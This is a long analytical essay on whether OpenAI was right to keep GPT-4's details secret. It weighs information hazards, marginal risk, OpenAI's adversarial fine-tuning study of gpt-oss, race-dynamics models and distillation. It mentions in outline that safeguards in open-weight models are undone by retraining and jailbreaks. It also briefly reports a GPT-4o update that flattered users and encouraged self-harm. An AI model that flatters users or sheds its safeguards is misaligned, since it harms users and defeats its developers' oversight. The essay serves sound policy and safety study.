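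When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it showed its rivals how well a large language model now worked, because anyone could try the product. OpenAI could not have hidden that the approach worked without hiding the product. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also confirmed the general method. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual design for language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted using human feedback. So the main ideas were public, and OpenAI was mostly withholding quantities and details.

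Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that it is worth having. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that after OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

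Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include what he calls an intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's valuable knowledge. The details of GPT-4 were hazardous to OpenAI in that sense, even if they were harmless to everyone else. Bostrom also didn't try to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of sharing information. Calling a detail an information hazard therefore doesn't show that a developer should withhold it. The developer still has to say whom disclosure would harm, how badly, and what people would lose through secrecy.

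### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, asked whether publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people trying to stop them. Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have discovered the same thing themselves or if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

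Defenders benefit from a publication under the same conditions as attackers, but only if an effective defence also exists and they can spread it. Software flaws usually meet both requirements, because companies can often patch them within weeks. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone design a bunker.

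Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits are often, like those in locks, harder to fix than those in software. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. They also noted that the defenders are sometimes large companies such as Facebook, which could probably have made the discovery themselves and so gain less from its publication.

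"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and outside oversight of laboratories, so a developer could accept the analysis and still decide to publish.

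What a laboratory publishes also determines who benefits. A new scientific insight is most useful to strong laboratories that were already close to it, while code helps less skilled people who couldn't have written it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

### The items OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

If OpenAI had said in March 2023 exactly how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, the number would have been useless to a fraudster or terrorist, but a wealthy company or government could have used it to budget for a similar model and perhaps avoid an expensive failure. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers, and harm would have followed only if somebody misused the model it built.

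Such a company could also have made an estimate without OpenAI's help. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the month of the launch, contains a guess, based on a chart in OpenAI's report, that GPT-4 had around 17 trillion parameters. The guess depended on several assumptions and may have been far off, so OpenAI's secrecy kept something from outsiders. A rival that had trained large models could presumably have made a better estimate.

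The number would also have been useful to defenders. To work out who else could soon build such a model, a government has to know roughly how much computing it takes.

The table asks the same questions about each item. The times are rough judgments about the position in March 2023.

| Item | Who could use it, and for what harm | How soon they could get it otherwise | Who would use it for defence |
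|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Developers planning a similar model, which somebody might then misuse | Within weeks, as a rough estimate | Researchers forecasting what larger models will be able to do |
| Hardware | Developers choosing chips for a similar model | Within months, from suppliers or former staff | Governments tracking who could build such a model |
| Computing | Developers setting a budget for a similar model | Within weeks, as a rough estimate | Governments deciding which developers to inspect |
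| Dataset | For a list of sources, nobody with any obvious harm in mind; for the prepared text itself, developers who want to save work | Much of the raw text was already public, but matching the selection might take a year | Auditors checking for dangerous material, bias or test questions |
| Training method | Well-funded developers who lack the know-how, some of whom may be careless | At once in outline, from OpenAI's report; in detail, only by experimenting or by hiring OpenAI's staff | Researchers studying why models misbehave |
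| Weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, for fraud, propaganda or help with hacking | When another developer released an equally capable model, or when someone stole the weights | Researchers studying how the model works inside, and organizations that need a private copy |

The safety case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, the only item that people can misuse without first building a model. Releasing them therefore creates a far larger group of possible attackers. OpenAI couldn't have taken back either the weights or facts about its chips once they were published, but copied weights keep working, while such facts lose their value as other developers learn the same things.

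The training method is a harder case, because a careless developer could have used it. But few developers had the money to use it but not the skill to work it out themselves, and some of those would have been careful. Whether OpenAI should have worried about the rest depends on how fast rivals were catching up anyway.

The information-hazard argument for secrecy is weakest for training data sources, since a list of them is nearly harmless and useful for defence. An auditor could use the list to check whether the model was trained on material about dangerous biology, which can considerably affect what people can later make it do.

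### Marginal risk and Sutskever's threshold

Dean Ball judged Kimi K3 by its "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed a way to assess this added danger, comparing an open-weight model with closed models as well as older tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Say who the attackers are, what they would do and what resources they have.
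2. Work out how great the risk is without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that people already have.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out steps for assessing how much risk open models add beyond existing technology, and applies them to seven earlier studies of misuse. Six of those studies had left the analysis incomplete. The six weren't necessarily wrong, but none of them showed on its own that open models had made people less safe.

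Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could also use the new models and had better access to their own systems. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Many image generators run on an ordinary laptop or phone, users can easily get round the safeguards on open ones, and victims have few good defences. The judgment about software dates from February 2024 and may not hold for today's models, which are much better at hacking.

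These cases don't fit Sutskever's threshold well. He called open-sourcing a great thing while models are at the lower end of capability, but an image generator that can't plan or reason can already do serious harm. In the same period, language models with far broader abilities apparently added little to the danger from hackers. A developer would do better to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm than to look for one level of general capability above which release becomes irresponsible.

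Each threshold would also move as other models come out and defences improve. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads, and answering those questions would help more in locating a threshold than measuring how capable the model is.

Sutskever's basic claim still holds, since some models may add more danger than a society can cope with. It now has support from Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which releases weights and so has more to lose from accepting the claim than OpenAI did in 2023. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They say that a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, and that the limit should be lower for an open-weight model than for one whose use the developer can still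 control.

None of this shows that GPT-4 was above any threshold, and OpenAI published no analysis of how much releasing its weights would have added to the risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with part of the reasoning behind marginal risk. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because it adds little to what is already known or because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Suppose twelve developers in turn each release a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its own release added little, but the last model is about 80 per cent more dangerous than the one available before the first release.

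A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider both the risk the release would add and the total risk. If it ignores what is already public, it may withhold a model that nobody needs for an attack, which gives up the benefits of release without protecting anyone.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied some of this reasoning before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then tested it to estimate what such an attacker could do. They assumed the attacker had expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing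 but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The biology tests measured whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, explain failed experiments, answer long questions about biological threats and supply practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The hacking tests used competition puzzles of professional difficulty and five simulated computer networks.

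OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss with the company's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from China, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On the tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model already came close to the version OpenAI meant to release. The modified model did worse than o3 on every hacking test, and no model got through any of the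 simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk without advancing the frontier much. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI controlled how o3 was used, and by Tse and colleagues' reasoning a model without that protection should have to meet a stricter limit. The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant, but it probably exaggerated the risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers had not modified the other models to make them more dangerous.

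Being close in capability to existing models also doesn't make a model safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on the test of practical biological knowledge. It puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on that test, while OpenAI's study puts the modified version of gpt-oss one point above o3, so the two are nearly level on either figure.

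OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have missed the worst case. They had limited data and fairly simple tools, most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some results were noisy. Attackers can also apply techniques invented later to the same weights. The researchers warned developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk, in case small steps added up to a dangerous level. They added that if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach "High".

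Even so, the study was much better support for a release decision than anything OpenAI had offered for its secrecy about GPT-4. Outsiders could see what the researchers had measured and argue about whether it was enough. A year later, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

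### Whether safeguards survive release

A developer can put filters around a model on its own servers, but someone who has the weights can run the model without them, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the model itself. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have repeatedly undone such safeguards with modest further training, including safeguards that researchers had designed to resist it. They think that enough effort will defeat any of them, so the practical aim is to increase the effort required. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, also concludes that there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly developers can safeguard open-weight models.

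The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data of several small language models. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier safeguards.

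The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance in a document. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, so the effect of filtering seems to depend on how thorough it is. Filtering may also suit biology better than cybersecurity, because a language model can be useful without knowing much about pathogens but can hardly help people secure software without learning something about how to break it.

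If filtering works for larger models, it will weaken Sutskever's argument in one respect, because a developer could then release a model that was generally very capable but lacked knowledge of the most dangerous subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives him some support by warning that some models, if released with open weights, might enable acute misuse even if they have safeguards.

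The evidence of actual misuse is clearest for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have altered thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. That number shows how readily people remove safeguards, but it is a poor measure of harm because many of them may only want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them.

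Closed models can also reveal hazardous information. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, points out that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Developers therefore have imperfect control over closed models, but almost none over open-weight models they have released. If the developer of a closed model discovers a jailbreak, it can at least try to block it for every user.

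### Openness as a safety measure

Open release can also make AI safer. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, repeat its experiments and find faults that it missed or did not disclose. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which outsiders can no longer repeat experiments that used them. Defenders such as power companies can also adapt an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

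One of the best safeguards against the dangers of open weights came from researchers who relied on openness. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on a public dataset, copied the architecture of an open model and used another open-weight model to help build their data filter. They then released their code and models so that others could test the result. They could not have done this work with GPT-4, because they would have needed to change its training data and retrain it.

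But finding a fault in a released model is easier than fixing it everywhere. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote, and which OpenAI could not withdraw.

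If a model gives bad medical advice, most hospitals will install the corrected version once they hear about the problem, but people who want a model's help making weapons will keep the old one. Openness therefore protects much better against mistakes than against deliberate misuse, and Sutskever's argument was about misuse.

A developer can get some of the benefits of release before it publishes a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and leaves the developer free to stop. After the weights are published, the earlier precautions help only to the extent that they changed the model or gave defenders a head start.

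Publishing GPT-4's weights alone would not have satisfied the critics who wanted to know about its training data. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should also be open about their research, methods and evaluations. With gpt-oss, OpenAI published the weights, the most hazardous item in the table, but withheld the training data, whose origin is the least hazardous. OpenAI's study gives a reasonable defence of publishing the weights but is not relevant to withholding the data.

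In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This comes close to the independent scrutiny that Whittlestone wanted. But unless the advisers were free to publish their conclusions, everyone else would still have to take OpenAI's word for what they advised.

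## What arguments about an AI race do and do not support

Openness can be dangerous even if nobody misuses a model. When several developers compete to build very powerful AI, each has a reason to cut safety work to finish first, a pressure researchers call race dynamics. A company that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up, which may increase the pressure on everyone.

### Critics who wanted a bigger admission

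Some critics agree that OpenAI's early openness was a mistake but think the company made a larger one by speeding up the AI race. Scott Alexander argued against openness in the week after OpenAI's launch. Altman and Levy had discussed Dr. Evil, who would use AI to do harm. Alexander worried more about Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first and doesn't check whether his AI might get out of control, while his competitor, Dr. Good, tests his own system for as long as necessary.

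In Alexander's hypothetical, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race against Dr. Good because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with all the best researchers joining Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes what he learns, Dr. Amoral doesn't need the best researchers. He can wait for Dr. Good to work out the principles, then build the system while Dr. Good is still testing. Under full openness, the most careless developer in the world therefore determines how soon the system is built.

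Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and AIs were easy to control, since the main question would then be who controlled them. But he thought the founders exaggerated the danger of concentrated power, because governments regulate or break up companies that grow too strong. He preferred constitutional government to Google ruling the world, but he thought human extinction would be far worse than either.

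That comparison leaves out how likely each outcome is. If extinction is ten times as bad as permanent rule by one company, a policy that makes extinction 1 percentage point more likely would still be worth adopting if it made permanent rule 20 points less likely. Alexander clearly thought OpenAI's tradeoff was much worse than this, but neither he nor the founders put numbers on it.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require a great deal of computing power. If so, Alexander's Dr. Amoral couldn't build one from published plans alone, because he would also need an enormous data center. Openness would then be less dangerous than Alexander feared, but it would also spread control less than Altman hoped.

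By 2023 Alexander was objecting mainly to OpenAI's speed. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) replies to the essay in which Altman called the original thinking about openness wrong, but it doesn't discuss that remark. Alexander compared the essay to a promise by ExxonMobil to behave responsibly once climate change became a real threat, without apologizing for the oil it had already sold. He granted that OpenAI's chatbots had hurt nobody, but argued that by building them the company had used up time that researchers needed to learn how to control more powerful systems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave those researchers eight years instead of twenty.

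Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The change in their forecasts shows only that they were surprised, and OpenAI was not the only company making progress.

He also blamed OpenAI's founding. DeepMind had been the first big AI company, and people worried about AI had hoped it could go slowly with nobody close behind. Then Musk and the others set up a competitor. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that OpenAI became a close competitor to DeepMind and, by sharing its results, made it easier for others to compete too, including some that might care less about safety.

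On this view, OpenAI's leaders regretted planning to share their work when they should have regretted speeding it up. But this criticism assumes that DeepMind would have gone slowly if left alone, and Musk started OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google to be careful.

### The case for releasing early

Altman's essay answered the complaint about speed by arguing that people can't prepare well for AI in the abstract. If OpenAI releases weaker systems first, he said, governments can write rules, workers can adjust, and everyone can find out what goes wrong "while the stakes are relatively low". If it worked in secret until it had AGI, society would have to cope with everything at once.

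Alexander answered that Altman's argument supports releasing a model, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Nobody believed society had adapted to ChatGPT by then. Altman gave a good reason not to develop AI in secret and release it suddenly, but a company can release models gradually at many speeds.

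Alexander then tried to construct better arguments for speed on OpenAI's behalf. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones and can slow down and use up this lead whenever they like. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two extra years with chatbots, but slowing down just before dangerous AI arrives would give them two extra years with the systems that matter most. So the careful developers should go fast now and save their lead for then.

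Another argument is that if developers find the most efficient methods early, further progress will require ever larger data centers, which take years to build and are hard to hide. If they don't, a fairly clever AI might find those methods itself and improve abruptly. Alexander also considered the hope that a frightening but limited accident would make governments act, and that faster progress now might bring the accident early enough to leave them time before a catastrophe.

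All of these arguments involve giving up time now to gain time later, and Alexander doubted that this would work. A company would have to keep its lead and then use it for safety work instead of selling products. He didn't think any company had kept a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small companies soon had image generators that rivaled its DALL-E. He wrote this before GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 stayed ahead for longer than he might have expected.

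### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, models how rational teams would behave in a race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

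The parameter μ measures how much a team's ability matters, relative to its recklessness, in deciding who wins the race. When μ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions, but when μ is close to 0, no team takes any.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

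Armstrong and colleagues then found the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With n teams, it depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

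In each case s stops at 1 if the formula gives more than that.

The formula for the lead follows from the second team's incentives. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so its chance of then succeeding is below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the second team to overtake it.

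In an example with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has a capability of 0.9. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and A wins with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.45, and A wins with a risk of 40 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of 0.3 because its lead is 0.3, and it wins with a risk of 70 per cent. A therefore takes more risk when it knows that B is close behind.

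The risk depends on the teams' capabilities, which are set by chance, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all possible capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, the average risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1. In the example, this is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent. When each team knows every team's capability, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is at least e, which is 52 per cent in the example. The table gives the average risk for this case and two variations, all with μ = 1.5.

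| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other, and in these examples it is more dangerous when there are more teams. Surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they don't know how strong any team is, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

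Among other simplifications, the race model assumes that every team understands the danger. Dr. Amoral doesn't believe in the danger and would always choose a safety level of 0. With e = 1, his presence would not change the choice of a leader that wants to be sure of winning. To be sure of beating a rival that takes no precautions, the leader must set its safety level no higher than its lead, and it would have chosen a level equal to its lead anyway.

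### Publishing scores and withholding methods

When a company in a race shares information, it may change what rivals know about its strength, or it may make them stronger. The surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns only the first effect. The paper's model assigns each team a fixed capability at random, and learning a rival's capability doesn't help a team build an AI. If the leader publishes its methods, however, the second team becomes more capable and the lead shrinks.

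When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published the test scores but withheld the methods. Withholding them might reduce the risk of disaster by preserving the company's lead. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.6 over one rival, with e = 1 and all capabilities known. It chooses a safety level of 0.6. If publishing its methods would halve the lead, its safety level would fall to 0.3 and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. This is a better safety argument for OpenAI's secrecy than Sutskever's 2023 comments about misuse, because it applies to methods as well as weights and doesn't depend on how dangerous GPT-4 was. It also means that trying to stay ahead of competitors, which Sutskever ranked as the first reason for secrecy, can improve safety.

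However, the argument works only if the leader uses its lead for safety work. The leader in the race model always does, because it gains nothing by winning easily. A real company can instead use its lead to sell products or start on its next AI model sooner. When Sutskever explained the secrecy to The Verge, he did not describe OpenAI's lead as time for safety work.

Publishing GPT-4's scores probably did little harm, although it may look like the kind of disclosure that raises risk in the race model. With two teams and e = 1, the average risk rises only from 50 to 52 per cent when teams that know their own strength also learn each other's. With e = 0.5, it falls slightly. Most of the risk that information adds comes from teams learning their own strength, which any developer does when it tests its models. The scores also helped governments and the public see what was coming.

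Sharing can also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects, and they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In their model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), so a policy that halves both leaves safety unchanged. A developer therefore can't use the model to decide whether to publish its methods unless somebody estimates both effects, and OpenAI did not publish such an estimate for GPT-4.

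Altman's plan to share the benefits of AI could make a race safer, because a team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to gamble. OpenAI had gone further in its 2018 charter, promising that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander called this a great start but asked who would decide whether a project was careful enough and whether its chances were better than even. If OpenAI decides, a rival can't rely on its help and has little reason to take fewer risks.

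### Effects that pull in opposite directions

Bostrom returned to the subject after OpenAI's launch, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly releasing code and freely publishing algorithms and ideas, so his arguments concern methods more than model weights.

He thought a laboratory that chose on its own to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he considered this less important than Alexander did. He worried more about the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

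If a method of controlling an advanced AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can stop to do this work, but one with a month's lead would have to let a competitor go first. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the controls. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI worse at its job, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower.

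But openness also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of AI, which OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent. It also lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thought this could matter a lot, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is. They will soon notice if it can't do what they claim, but an unsafe AI may seem fine for years.

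Whether openness spreads control of AI depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, publishing algorithms shifts influence from a laboratory that happens to make a breakthrough to governments and wealthy companies. That spreads control beyond one company, though hardly to everyone. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could concentrate control, since a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win the race.

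Bostrom also doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same published code may all end up with the same flaw. Even if the AIs did restrain one another, they might not protect people. Competition among many groups of modern humans did not help the other human species that lived alongside them.

He tentatively concluded that a closer race would probably increase the risk of human extinction, though outside work on safety would be valuable. He saw a stronger case for openness if one cares mainly about people alive today, because they would gain most from getting AI's benefits soon. He thought sharing safety techniques was good on either view.

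Bostrom also considered being open early and closing later, which is roughly what Sutskever had planned in his 2016 email. Anything a laboratory publishes long before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. This counts against the claim that OpenAI's early openness was a mistake. But Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, it has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI. If OpenAI always intended to close, its early openness did little harm and was perhaps useful, but it offered little protection against the monopoly the founders feared.

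### How quickly rivals caught up

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead had since changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

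Each model's period in first place ends when another model does better, so a rival may have matched it earlier. The model that replaces it can also be a newer one from the same company, so a company's lead can last longer than its model's.

OpenAI first showed o1 in September 2024 and hid much of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost by the end of January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Hiding the reasoning did not stop a competitor from building the same kind of model in less than half a year.

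A model can do well on tests and still be less useful, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely too sweeping, but they were contrasting R1 with newer open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they thought could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in general lagged the best models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of the year. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model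 as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these calculations.

That standard is generous, since a model can meet it and still probably be the weaker of the two. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. They gave two other reasons why four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

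The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking and related work, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The newsletter Interconnects adds that indexes like Epoch's assess programming with simple, standard tools, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones such as Claude Code. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how the models compare in actual use.

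On any of these figures, the leading developers had little time to spare by 2026. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example are longer than the average open-weight lag in Epoch's main estimate, and several times longer than the median model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for a year, which would have been long enough. If secrecy was meant to give developers time for safety work, the best time for that work was 2023, when Sutskever still thought capability was too low for safety to be the main concern.

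### Learning from a rival's model

A company can use distillation to learn from a rival's AI without knowing how the rival built it. For example, a developer that wants its model to fix software bugs could ask a stronger model to fix thousands of them, then train its own model to imitate those solutions. Its model would then have to find fewer solutions by trial and error.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that distillation closes "the costly final gap" between a strong basic model and one near the frontier. It doesn't think distillation fully explains the success of Chinese open models, because their developers also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. Dean Ball likewise doubted that Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 by distillation alone. These are opinions, however well informed, and an investor's account is weak evidence of how much any particular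 company copied.

Altman's formula of sharing access to AI systems instead of the systems themselves does not prevent distillation, which requires only access. Even if OpenAI keeps its methods and weights secret, a competitor can train its own model on the API's outputs. OpenAI can limit this by hiding the model's reasoning, as it did with o1, or by closing accounts that show suspicious patterns of use. Sequoia expects such enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. OpenAI would have to stop selling access to its best models to prevent distillation entirely.

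Releasing the weights would make distillation even easier, because OpenAI could no longer count a rival's queries or close its account. An API therefore protects a lead better than open weights do, but less well than OpenAI's secrecy about its methods might suggest, because a rival can copy what a model does without knowing how it learned to do it.

### What would have happened under openness

GPT-4 stayed ahead of rival models for a year, which is the best evidence that secrecy preserved a lead, but nobody knows how long the lead would have lasted if OpenAI had published its methods. It might have lasted six months, in which case secrecy doubled it. But if a shortage of chips and long training times were rivals' main obstacles, publishing might have shortened the lead by only a few weeks.

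Computing power mattered. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM models were only months behind. To stay that close with so much less computing power, a company needs good methods, which can come from its own researchers, other companies' papers, new hires or distillation. The figures don't separate these sources, so they can't show how much OpenAI's papers would have added.

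OpenAI's shorter leads since GPT-4 don't show that secrecy stopped slowing its competitors. ChatGPT's success gave other companies a strong reason to invest in language models, which would have shortened those leads whatever OpenAI published. A comparison with the lead OpenAI had with GPT-3, whose methods it described at length in 2020, would have the same problem, because fewer companies were trying to build such models then.

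If OpenAI had kept publishing, some other developers might have published more in return, and OpenAI would have learned from them. Its lead might have been shorter, but there might also have been less enmity, and under Armstrong and colleagues' formula these effects could cancel out. Epoch measured the lead when the leading companies had mostly stopped sharing their methods, so its measurement doesn't show what the lead would have been if they had kept sharing.

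Better evidence could come from tracing how individual secrets spread. If researchers knew when Google or DeepSeek learned how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and whether each company worked it out itself or hired someone who knew, they could estimate how long each secret had delayed competitors. Only the companies and their former employees have most of that information, and they have commercial reasons not to share it.

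## Whether Sutskever's prediction came true

Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI is unwise. He was predicting both that open release of powerful AI would become unwise and that everyone would soon see this. The first prediction could come true without the second.

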